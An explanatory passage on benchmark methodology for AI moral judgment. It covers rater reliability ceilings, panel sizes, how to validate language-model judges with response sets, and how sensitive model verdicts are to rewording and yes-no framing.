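The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating, r:

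reliability of k raters' average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is a shortcut for the panel-planning calculation in generalizability theory. With the kappa of 0.42 from the four dilemmas as r, the results are:

| Raters per item | Reliability of their average | Ceiling for a perfect model | Expected correlation of one more rater with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
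| 10 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Adding raters to a panel makes its average more precise but doesn't increase agreement between raters. With 100 raters, a perfect model could correlate almost 1 with the panel's average, but one more rater would correlate only 0.64 with it, and any two raters would correlate 0.42 with each other.

The ceiling also depends on how much the items' true scores differ. Suppose a benchmark includes only contested cases, with the share of the population who would answer "acceptable" spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent. The true scores then barely vary, while individual answers to each item vary almost as much as they can. With ten raters per item the ceiling is about 0.35, and with 100 it is still only 0.76. A low correlation on the most contested cases may therefore reflect the size of the panel more than the quality of the model, so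 builders should calculate a separate ceiling for each level of agreement.

A model can exceed these limits if its input identifies the rater. The invented Panels A and B both had a single-rating reliability of 0.40, so a model that predicts from the item alone can be expected to correlate at most 0.63 with single answers from either panel. A model given each rater's settled views could reach a correlation equal to the square root of the correlation between a rater's earlier and later answers, which is 0.89 in Panel A (√0.80) and 0.72 in Panel B (√0.52). A builder who scores predictions of individual raters therefore needs to retest those raters to find the ceiling.

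### Why two people's agreement is not the limit

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a 2016 study of how people and software label the mood of tweets, was that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance". The idea is appealing because it seems odd that software could agree with people more than people agree with each other.

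In the four dilemmas, Model A agrees with the raters more often than they agree with each other. Two of the ten raters, picked at random, give the same answer 72.8 percent of the time. Model A, which always gives the majority answer, agrees with a randomly picked rater 82.5 percent of the time, because 33 of the 40 votes went to the majority. When two raters disagree, either one may hold the minority view. Model A never holds it, so it disagrees with a rater only when that rater is in the minority. In a large population where a share p holds the majority view, two randomly picked people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while Model A agrees with a randomly picked person with probability p. If p is 60 percent, two people agree 52 percent of the time, and Model A agrees with a person 60 percent of the time.

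Model A can do this without any moral insight. A company that announces that its model agrees with people more than they agree with each other may have shown only that the model gives the most common answer.

Recent papers still make the mistake of treating agreement between raters as a cap on models' scores. In a pilot study on astronomy in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team each labeled 90 items. Their kappa was 0.17, and the researchers wrote that this number "caps everything". Yet every model agreed with the professional team slightly more than the non-expert did, so the low agreement did not cap the models' scores. It is still a serious problem, because nobody can tell from these labels which judge is any good. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures,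 compares models with the average of at least three raters but reports the agreement between pairs of raters as the "rater ceiling". Deng, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers measure different things.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67 percent on F1, a common accuracy measure, and human raters scored 57 percent. Models can therefore exceed the human score, but uncertain labels still limit how well even an expert can do. If each label has only a 60 percent chance of matching the expert's answer, the expert can't be expected to score much above 60 percent, and has almost no chance of scoring over 80 percent on 100 or more items. A novice may score nearly as well. In the paper's own data, models that were weak on clear items outperformed people on uncertain ones, where everyone scored low.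 A benchmark builder who saw only the uncertain items could easily mistake a weak model for an expert.

### Ceilings for average ratings

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated how far the usual bound falls short in a field that has long relied on it. Researchers compare essay-scoring software with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between grades more heavily than small ones. For datasets with two graders per essay, Uto derives two ceilings. The theoretical ceiling, for a model that knows every essay's true score, is the square root of the reliability of the two graders' average. The human-like ceiling is for a model that makes as much error as one grader:

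human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one grader × reliability of the average)

The same formula produced the last column of the table above. Uto's averages for two sets of student essays were:

| Dataset | Agreement between two graders | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE (English learners) | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

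The strongest model on ELLIPSE scored above 0.501, which is better than one more grader would do but still well below the ceiling. The figure of 0.501 is therefore not the limit on a model's score. The comparison is approximate because the strongest models' scores come from other studies with slightly different setups. Simulations supported the estimated ceilings. With the noisiest graders, a perfect model scored 0.797, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.806, while two graders agreed at only 0.482.

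These ceilings assume that graders make independent errors of similar size. Uto warns that if graders share a bias, averaging won't remove it, and the real ceiling may be lower than the estimate. For example, if all ten raters for a moral benchmark took "acceptable" to mean "legal", the estimated ceiling would be high. A model with the same misunderstanding could come close to it, while a model that understood the question as the builder intended would score lower.

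Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report two reference points of this kind. They collected 14,706 ratings from 304 people of how strongly 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", suggest a woman, a man or a non-binary person. The first reference point is the leave-one-out correlation, which correlates each rater's ratings with the average of all the others' and then averages the results. The second is the square root of the intraclass correlation for the averaged ratings, which is the ceiling for a perfect model if ratings of an item differ only by independent noise.

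Wan and colleagues describe both measures as ceilings, but a model can exceed the leave-one-out correlation. In their results, the 16 language models' correlations centered around or exceeded it for descriptions of women and non-binary people. It measures how closely a typical rater agrees with the others, so it is useful to someone who wants to replace a rater with a model. A few careless raters can lower it, which makes every model look better by comparison.

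Real datasets often have five raters for one item and fifty for another, and people disagree more about some items than others. Yes-or-no moral judgments always have this second feature, because votes vary most on an even split and not at all on a unanimous item. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, offers a ceiling for such data:

Rho-Perfect = √((variance of the item averages − average squared standard error) / variance of the item averages)

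The standard error of each item's average comes from the spread and number of its own ratings. With equal panels, the result equals the square root of the one-way intraclass correlation that Wan and colleagues used. For the four dilemmas it is 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 in the table because this method adjusts for the small number of items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each, so four dilemmas illustrate the arithmetic but are too few for a trustworthy estimate.

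The squared value should predict how closely two similar panels' averages would correlate. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two separate panels had rated, so he split the raters of four datasets in half. For movie ratings, the predicted and observed correlations were both 0.73. For one set of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the observed correlation was 0.30. A standard intraclass correlation that assumes panels of equal size gave 0.90 for the movies, which had between 5 and 583 ratings each.

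Rho-Perfect assumes that raters of the same item answer independently, but forum commenters who read earlier verdicts before adding their own probably don't. If they copy one another, they will agree more than they would have alone, and the estimated ceiling will be too high for a new panel.

Cumlin also shows how to use a ceiling when a model does badly on some items. A model that predicts speech quality correlated 0.87 with people's average ratings overall, where the ceiling was 0.95, but only 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling, the traditional correction for attenuation, gives estimates of 0.92 and 0.56 for the model's correlation with the true averages. Unreliable ratings therefore explain some of the drop on distorted clips, but the model is also worse at them. The same calculation on contested and uncontested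 moral cases would help separate a model's failures from noise in the panel's ratings.

### Ceilings for accuracy

The square-root rule applies to correlations with an average. Accuracy needs a different calculation, and the result depends on the answer key. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes scoring against one randomly chosen rater, the panel's majority, and the full distribution of answers.

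When a model is scored against a randomly chosen rater, it does best by giving the most popular answer to each item. Its unavoidable error on that item is the share of people who chose a different answer. Model A already answers this way, so if the ten raters' votes matched the population exactly, its 82.5 percent would be the highest possible score of this kind.

Inoshita also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to convert the entropy of people's answers (a measure of how unpredictable they are) into a minimum error rate. This bound is looser than the exact calculation when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, both methods give the same result for each item, so builders who collect yes-or-no verdicts can count the minority's share instead.

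Both methods require the share of the population that would choose each answer, which a small panel estimates badly. If people are evenly split, three raters will still split at least two to one. On average, the larger side will have 75 percent of the votes, so the unavoidable error will look like 25 percent when it is really 50. Statistical corrections exist, but they give different results. Inoshita applied several to GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by about 3.4 people each. For one classifier, the estimated share of its errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38 to 103 percent.

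A share above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats one as a sign that the estimated limit is wrong. The lowest estimates came from subtracting presumed annotation noise without fully correcting for the small panels, and the highest came from methods that did correct for them. Depending on the method, a researcher could have concluded that the classifier had much room to improve or that it had reached the human limit. The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Estimates also varied widely for offensiveness and irony datasets with about five raters per item. A benchmark builder with three or five raters per dilemma therefore has little basis for claiming that a model has reached the human limit.

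### How small panels distort a score

When the answer key is a majority label, it changes from panel to panel. Suppose 60 percent of a population finds an act acceptable. The majority of a three-person panel will still label it unacceptable about 35 percent of the time. The second column of the table shows how slowly this error rate falls as the panel grows. The third column is for builders who score against the rating distribution. It shows the average error, on an evenly split item, of a model that states the population's share exactly.

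| Raters per item | Chance that the key holds the minority's answer (60–40 item) | Average error of a perfect model (50–50 item) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 11 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 101 | 2% | 0.04 |

If people split 60–40 on every case in a benchmark and the majority vote of three raters sets each label, a model that always gave the population's majority answer would score only about 65 percent on average. Two separate panels of three would choose the same label on just 54 percent of cases. If 90 percent of people agreed on each case, about 3 percent of the labels would differ from the population's majority answer. Three raters may therefore be enough for a benchmark of easy cases, such as one that has discarded every disputed item, but not for a benchmark of contested cases.

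A score against the distribution avoids the sudden flip from one label to the other, but even a perfect model should be expected to have some error. On the four dilemmas, if the ten raters' shares happened to equal the population's, a model that stated those shares would have an average error of about 0.07 against a new panel of ten. Model B's error against the original panel is only 0.0375, so some of its apparent precision may come from fitting these ten people in particular.

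The floor is higher when the builder also estimates the model's share from a limited number of answers, as Russo and colleagues did. With about 32 human judgments and 32 model answers on an evenly split dilemma, the standard error is 0.088 for each share and 0.125 for the difference between them. A perfect model would therefore show an average error of about 0.10. The GPT models' error on the most contested dilemmas is about 0.34, so sampling error alone does not explain their poor match with people there. But the floor is zero on unanimous cases and highest on even splits, so even a perfect model would show some of the rise in error from easy to contested dilemmas.

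In the same study, prompts that contained commenters' values reduced the error on the most contested dilemmas to 0.05, which is surprisingly low. Part of the human sampling error doesn't count here because the researchers had sorted dilemmas by the observed human split, but 32 independent answers from a model would still miss a nearly even split by about 0.07 on average. Those dilemmas may have had more judgments than average, or the model's answers may have varied less than independent draws would. A builder who gets a score below the floor should find out why before treating it as a good result.

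Benchmark builders can nearly eliminate the sampling error from a model's answers by collecting more of them, which costs little. Reducing the sampling error from the human panels requires paying additional raters. Builders can estimate the error that remains by simulating a perfect model with their existing panel sizes, and report it next to the scores.

### More cases or more raters

With money for 1,000 ratings, a benchmark builder could ask one person about each of 1,000 cases or 100 people about each of ten. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this choice by simulation, because no existing dataset has enough ratings to try every combination. They fitted statistical distributions to seven real datasets and generated artificial ratings from them. They also simulated an ideal model, which drew its answers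 from the same distribution as the human raters, and a second model whose answers were slightly distorted. They then checked whether a significance test could detect that the ideal model was better.

Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. Even with 1,000 items, finding a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. For a fixed total number of ratings, it often worked better to use fewer items and have as many as 100 people rate each one. The best balance depended on the metric, however. When the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items generally helped more than adding raters, because a small change in an average seldom changes which model is closer.

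In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to categorical answers, which are closer to moral verdicts. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and panels of 1 to 500 raters. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect a moderately distorted model, with the best panel size at that budget in brackets. The distribution error is the sum of the gaps between the model's and the raters' shares for each answer.

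| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings (1 per item) | 1,000 ratings (120 per item) |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings (1 per item) | 500 ratings (80 per item) |
| D3CODE (offensive comments) | 2,500 ratings (2 per item) | 1,000 ratings (140 per item) |

One rater per item is best for ranking two models by accuracy, even though a single rater's answer makes a poor key, because random mistakes in the key largely cancel over thousands of items. Larger panels also hide the difference between the models. With more answers per item, the slightly distorted model's most common answer is usually right too, so its accuracy catches up. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86 percent of runs with one rating per item, but in only 23 percent with ten items and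 250 ratings each. Many of the other runs were presumably ties.

An answer key built from one rater per case can rank models even if it is wrong about a large share of contested cases. To report what most people think about a particular case, a benchmark builder needs a large panel for that case, however many other cases the benchmark contains.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the builder divides them well between items and raters. However, the best divisions for distribution error in the table leave only six to eight items. Eight dilemmas are too few to represent the range of moral questions, even if the difference between two models is statistically significant. The simulation also makes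 the worse model slightly wrong on every item, whereas real models tend to do well on some kinds of case and badly on others. A builder with eight cases could easily miss the kinds a model handles badly. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not explore other patterns of error or check their results with newly collected data.

Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a different person. But one rater judges many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on most of them. The 40 votes on the four dilemmas came from ten people, so they contain less information about the population than votes from 40 people would. To measure how much this matters, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeatedly resampled real datasets, first choosing raters separately for each item and then keeping each rater's answers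 together across items. In DICES, every rater had judged every conversation, while in the Toxicity dataset, the same small group had judged each batch of 20 comments. They created the worse model by randomly changing 20 or 30 percent of its answers.

| Dataset and metric | Answers changed | Ratings needed, raters not tracked | Ratings needed, raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
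| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

The best panel size often rose as well. For mean absolute error with 30 percent of answers changed, it went from 40 to 100 raters on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. These figures are rough because the researchers tested only certain budgets and had to reuse the same raters many times to simulate large panels. But statistical theory predicts the same direction. A builder who ignores shared raters will usually be too confident that one model is better than another.

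For a benchmark of contested judgment, it would make sense to divide the ratings between varied cases and contested ones. With 10,000 ratings, a builder could collect five on each of 800 varied cases and 100 on each of 60 contested cases. The varied cases would cover more of the domain and support comparisons of accuracy. The contested cases would show how opinion divides, with an error floor of about 0.04 when it divides evenly. No one has tested this division, so the builder should simulate it with pilot data before collecting the full set.

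The builder must also decide how many cases to give each rater. More answers from each rater make that rater's judgments easier to predict, but estimating a population's view works better with many different raters. If 100 raters supplied all 10,000 ratings, each would give 100 answers, but the results would depend heavily on who those 100 people were.

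## Using a language model as the rater

When a benchmark asks for one-word verdicts, human ratings can be reused. Ten people judge each item once, and the builder can compare their verdicts with those of any number of models. When models answer in their own words, people have to rate each answer separately. With 500 dilemmas, 20 models and ten raters per answer, that takes 100,000 ratings, and each further model adds 5,000. Many builders therefore replace human raters with a language model, called a model judge, as *MoReBench* does for its rubrics.

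A judge's faults affect every score it gives. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that builders often use language-model judges without any human reference scores. Their margins of error then account for chance variation but not for uncertainty about the judge. Adding dilemmas would reduce only the uncertainty from chance. A judge that marks down any advice to report a relative, for example, would keep doing so however many dilemmas were added.

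More careful builders validate the judge first. They ask several people to rate a sample of responses, take the majority answer on each as its "gold label", and count how often the judge's answer matches it. If it usually does, they use the judge alone to rate the rest. A benchmark that uses free-text answers to avoid forcing a single verdict can therefore still depend on majority labels, because the builder used them to decide which judge to trust.

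### Picking one answer or marking every reasonable one

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this check can select the wrong judge. They trace much of the problem to the forced-choice format, which hides cases where a rater finds both answers reasonable. They propose letting raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply, and call the marked answers a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be only yes, only no, or both.

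An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a model of how a person's view becomes a vote. Each rater has a stable response set, the answers they would consistently endorse if they did the task carefully. Inattention may change it, for instance when a rater overlooks an answer they would have accepted, which gives the observed set. If that set contains more than one answer, the forced choice makes the rater pick from it. Across a population, this becomes

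vote shares = F × E × shares holding each stable set

where E is a table of the chances that error turns one set into another, and F is a table of the chances that a person with a given set picks each answer.

Suppose a model, asked about item 3, advises the woman to report her brother, and raters in two invented towns vote on whether that advice is acceptable.

| | Ashby | Milton |
|---|---|---|
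| Only "acceptable" is reasonable | 60% | 30% |
| Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | 40% | 10% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| **Forced choice: "acceptable"** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Forced choice: "unacceptable"** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Find "acceptable" reasonable | 60% | 90% |
| Find "unacceptable" reasonable | 40% | 70% |

In Milton, the people who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose, so "acceptable" gets 30 percent plus half of 60 percent. The votes are identical, but Ashby is divided into two camps, while most people in Milton accept both answers. With an even split, this vote is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 percent of people accepting both. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if nobody makes mistakes, vote shares don't determine the response sets when there are more possible sets than answers to choose from.

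Error can also shift the vote. If a tenth of the Milton residents who accept both answers noticed only "acceptable", the vote would move from 60 to 63 percent even though nobody's considered view had changed.

The difference between the towns matters for any benchmark that gives credit for reasonable verdicts. In an earlier example, a verdict counted as reasonable if at least 20 percent of the panel chose it, but people can find a verdict reasonable without choosing it. If the rule instead required at least half of the people to find a verdict reasonable, both verdicts would pass in Milton and only "acceptable" would pass in Ashby.

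The model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that all raters are equally error-prone on a given item and that everyone with the same response set is equally likely to pick each answer. The second assumption might not hold in Milton, where people who value family loyalty might nearly always resolve their doubt in the brother's favor. In a moral case, a mark next to both answers could also mean that the rater is undecided, that the answer depends on missing facts, or that the rater has a firm view but respects the other one. A builder has to say in the instructions which of these counts.

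### How the usual check picks the wrong judge

Suppose Milton's builder is choosing between two model judges and has sampled each many times. Judge X has the same pattern of response sets as Ashby. Judge Y has the same pattern as Milton, but whenever it finds both answers reasonable and has to choose, it outputs "unacceptable".

| | Milton residents | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: "acceptable" | 60% | 60% | 30% |
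| Find "acceptable" reasonable | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Find "unacceptable" reasonable | 70% | 40% | 70% |

Judge X gives the right majority label and the exact distribution of votes, so it scores better on every forced-choice measure than Judge Y, which gets the majority label wrong. Yet Judge Y matches what people in Milton find reasonable, while Judge X is off by 30 points on both answers. If an advice service wanted to withhold any advice that at least half of the residents could reasonably call unacceptable, Judge Y would withhold this advice and Judge X would let it through. Judge X would be the better choice in Ashby, but a builder who has only forced-choice data can't tell which town the raters resemble.

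Guerdan and colleagues give a similar example with different numbers. (One of its printed shares is 0.6, but the sets listed add up to 1.0. Correcting this makes the wrongly preferred judge look even worse.)

In simulations with 50 artificial judges, the usual measures worked about as well as the alternatives when people and judges leaned the same way on items where they accepted both answers. When they leaned in opposite directions, measures based on majority labels often selected poor judges. Careless errors by raters affected the choice of judge less, because every judge faces the same flawed ratings. But when those errors favored one answer, they could seriously distort direct estimates, such as how many outputs were toxic.

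### The toxicity experiment and its successor

The earlier version of the paper tested the idea on real ratings by having five commercial language models judge the toxicity of comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset. The judge that the usual validation selected performed 34 percent worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues' method selected. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a worst-case gap of 31 percent, which is the better figure to cite.

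A revision that covers eight models describes the method in more detail. The tasks included judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is fluent and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers sampled each judge ten times per item, using both forced-choice and response-set prompts. For each of several agreement measures, they chose the best judge and tested how well it decided which outputs to suppress (filtering) and how well it estimated how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

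The judges differed greatly in how they answered when unsure. When rating the fluency of summaries, a judge that picked "not fluent" had an estimated chance of about 10 to 53 percent of also accepting "fluent", depending on the judge. This is the most solid finding, because the researchers had both kinds of answer from the models. These differences also affected the choice of judge. One measure based on vote distributions ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at estimating how many summaries were fluent. That choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. These are old models, but newer ones could differ in the same way.

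The size of the gap is less certain, because no human rater in these experiments supplied a response set. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had seen in the models. Measures based on majority labels did badly even when it was small, while the best measure based on vote distributions did well until it reached about 20 to 30 percent. It is unknown whether the probability for people judging moral advice is above or below that level. The researchers also deliberately sampled comments whose toxicity raters disagreed about, so the gap on that task would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample of comments.

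Another reason for caution is that both jobs were defined by response sets, which gives a measure based on response sets a natural advantage at predicting success on them. For instance, an output counted as toxic if enough raters would include "toxic" among the reasonable answers. If a builder claims only that a judge predicts how most people would vote when forced to choose, forced choices are the right test, and the final result gives no reason to abandon them. The case for response sets is strongest when the benchmark claims to measure whether answers stay within a reasonable range.

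### Two judges that agree

Collecting human ratings is slow, so some builders compare model judges with one another and treat high agreement as a sign that the judges are reliable. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* shows that this can mislead, though its task was not a moral one. Raters read abstracts of astronomy papers and decided whether later research had answered a question that a computer system or a simple template had generated. On the same 90 items, the frontier models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed at a kappa of 0.60, while the non-expert and the professional team from the previous section agreed at 0.17. Each model agreed with the professionals at 0.21 and with the non-expert at 0.02.

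A benchmark builder who had looked only at the models would have seen fairly good agreement and might have concluded that the labels were reliable. But the comparison doesn't show that the models were wrong. Agreement between two people with such different expertise is a poor estimate of how well people can agree on this task. The models might also have rated the abstracts more accurately than either person, though their agreement with each other can't establish that.

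Judges can agree because they share a habit. Two older models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had an even higher kappa of 0.71. They rarely used the label "answered", choosing it two and four times in 90 items, whereas GPT-4.1 chose it 25 times. The study suggests that the two shared a cautious default. On a moral benchmark, two judges could agree almost perfectly because both approve of any answer that mentions several points of view and recommends talking to a professional.

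Two judges that each match the gold label on 70 percent of yes-or-no items can agree with each other on anywhere from 40 percent of the items, if they never make the same mistake, to 100 percent, if they make all the same mistakes. Low agreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the judges can be. If two judges agree on only 60 percent of such items, only one of them is right on each of the other 40 percent, so their average accuracy is at most 80 percent. On contested items the gold label is in doubt, and when two judges both approve of the advice to report the brother, we learn nothing about the four raters in ten who might object.

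Some checks on a judge don't require new human ratings. The astronomy study gave GPT-4.1 evidence from a different question than the one it was judging. The share of questions it judged to have any follow-up fell from 74 to 20 percent, which shows that it was responding to the evidence but still found a connection a fifth of the time when there should have been none. The study also replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions. GPT-4.1's agreement with its earlier answers was then only 0.57, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 when it repeated the task unchanged. A judge of moral advice might likewise react more to the word "acceptable" than to the definition in its instructions. Each check requires one extra run of the judge over the sample. A judge that fails them is unfit for use, but passing doesn't rule out a consistent moral bias.

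### What to collect and what it costs

A builder who already has forced-choice ratings can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small part of the sample, and using these pairs to estimate how the two relate. In their experiments, a measure based on about 100 pairs (200 according to an appendix) selected judges almost as well as one that used the true relationship. But those experiments used a single relationship for all items in a task, which is doubtful for moral cases. People who object to reporting a brother may well find the opposite answer reasonable too, while people who object to keeping a stranger's cash probably don't.

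Collecting 100 pairs on contested items and another 100 on clear ones would be safer. That requires 400 new answers if the builder has to ask both questions afresh, or 200 if the original raters can return. Even then the estimate is rough. If 40 of the 100 people chose "unacceptable" and 30 percent of those also accepted the opposite answer, the margin of error on that 30 percent would be about 14 points either way. When there are only two answers, marking both may take less effort than choosing between them. With many options, raters have to consider each one, so every rating takes longer and costs more. Guerdan and colleagues did not measure the added time or expense.

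The builder of a new benchmark can instead collect fewer ratings by adding a third option, "both are reasonable", and telling raters to choose it whenever they think so. The three options then match the three possible sets, so no information about the sets is lost. In the simulations, one rating per item in this format selected judges as well as three forced choices did. However, the builder no longer learns which way undecided raters lean, so this format is a poor fit for a claim about what most people would choose.

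The next step is to compare the judge with people's rating distribution and, where there are response sets, with the share of people who find each answer reasonable. For the second comparison, Guerdan and colleagues use the squared gap between the judge's share and people's share, summed over the possible answers. Judge X would score 0.18 on the advice in Milton and Judge Y would score 0. If only forced choices are available, they recommend one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the paper but the opposite direction in an appendix caption, so a builder should try both on pilot data. Sampling a judge ten times on each of 500 responses takes 5,000 calls, or 10,000 with both kinds of prompt. Human ratings cost more, and one to three per response are too few to describe a distribution. Ten raters on 200 responses, or 2,000 ratings, is a more realistic minimum for choosing a judge,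 and close comparisons between judges will need more.

Finally, the builder should report the judge's results separately for each level of human consensus. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 95 percent of 160 clear responses and on half of 40 contested ones. Its overall agreement of 86 percent hides the fact that it does no better than chance on the contested responses. Breaking down the results requires no new ratings, but it makes each figure less precise. At 80 percent agreement, the standard error is about 3 points for 200 responses and about 6 for 40. To report five levels of consensus as precisely as a single overall figure, the builder would need 1,000 responses instead of 200, or 10,000 human ratings at ten per response. With less money, it makes sense to use only two levels and spend most of the ratings on the contested one, where a judge is most likely to substitute its own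 habits for the public's divided views.

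## Checking the score against rewording, other tests and behaviour

Even with a carefully built key, a score can depend on how the builder questions the model. If Model M approves of the tax report when "acceptable" is the first option and disapproves when it is the second, its score on item 3 depends on the order of the options. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) points out that research has mostly tested whether models' moral judgments are plausible, and has paid less attention to whether they stay the same across equivalent phrasings. Builders can test for consistency by rewording the items. To find out whether a consistent answer means anything, they also have to compare it with the model's answers on other tests and with what the model does when it isn't asked for a verdict.

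### Rewording the case and the instructions

The largest recent rewording study is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The researchers took 2,939 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all preserved the core conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". Each model judged the original three times, and a flip is a verdict on a rewrite that differs from the model's most common verdict on the original. For a sample of 100 original posts, the researchers changed only the instructions.

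| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit (a sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added) | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| New point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) | 22.5% |
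| No instructions, so that the model gives free advice | 55.0% |

Some flips would happen without any edit, because models vary from run to run. On average, a model's three runs on the same original disagreed on 8.3 percent of posts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond this noise. But that figure overstates the noise in a single run, because three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model wavers between two verdicts, one further run would differ from its most common verdict on a third to two thirds as many posts, or roughly 3 to 6 percent. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect.

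The figure for point of view is harder to interpret. It combines a third-person version, which flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, with a first-person version, which flipped 21.3 percent even though the original posts were already in the first person. The first-person version also removed the forum's jargon and asked "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?". Most of the instability may therefore come from the new question rather than the point of view, and the two questions are arguably not equivalent. A benchmark builder who treats them as interchangeable has a problem with the construct as well as with the model.

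The last three rows come from a harder mix of cases, with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. The table therefore can't show that instructions matter more than wording. Still, moving the same instructions to a different place adds no moral information, and a flip rate above 20 percent is too high for a benchmark that reports results from one prompt.

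The free-advice figure depends partly on how the advice was classified. GPT-4.1-mini had to turn each piece of advice into a verdict, and two people who did the same for 100 deliberately difficult answers agreed on only 66 percent. Even so, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone was much lower when models gave free advice (9.2 percent) than when they had to give a verdict (38.2 percent). A benchmark that forces a verdict may make models seem harsher than users usually find them.

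The estimated chance of a flip was about twice as high when a model's answers to a post already varied a good deal between runs as when they hardly varied. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives an extreme example of the same fragility. It derives a model's ranking of moral principles from its choices between pairs of violations, and in one set of cases, swapping the order of the two options almost reversed the ranking.

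### What a yes-or-no answer contains

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of the woman's report to the tax office, and it says "yes" 30 percent of the time. Asked whether it opposes the report, it says "no" 90 percent of the time. The first result makes the model look like a critic of the report and the second makes it look like a supporter. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the model's stance from its response habit:

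stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull toward "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the share of answers in favor of the report when "yes" favors it, and p₂ is the share in favor when "no" favors it. The stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to favoring the report 60 percent of the time. The pull is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong tendency to say "no".

That tendency could arise because the model avoids the word "yes", prefers whichever option comes second, or prefers to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these factors separately in 1.35 million trials, using 20 well-known dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at several reasoning settings. Reversing the printed order separates the effect of position from that of the word. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B then separates the effect of the word from that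 of the verdict it expresses. Huang calls the remaining preference for affirming or rejecting the proposal "verdict attachment".

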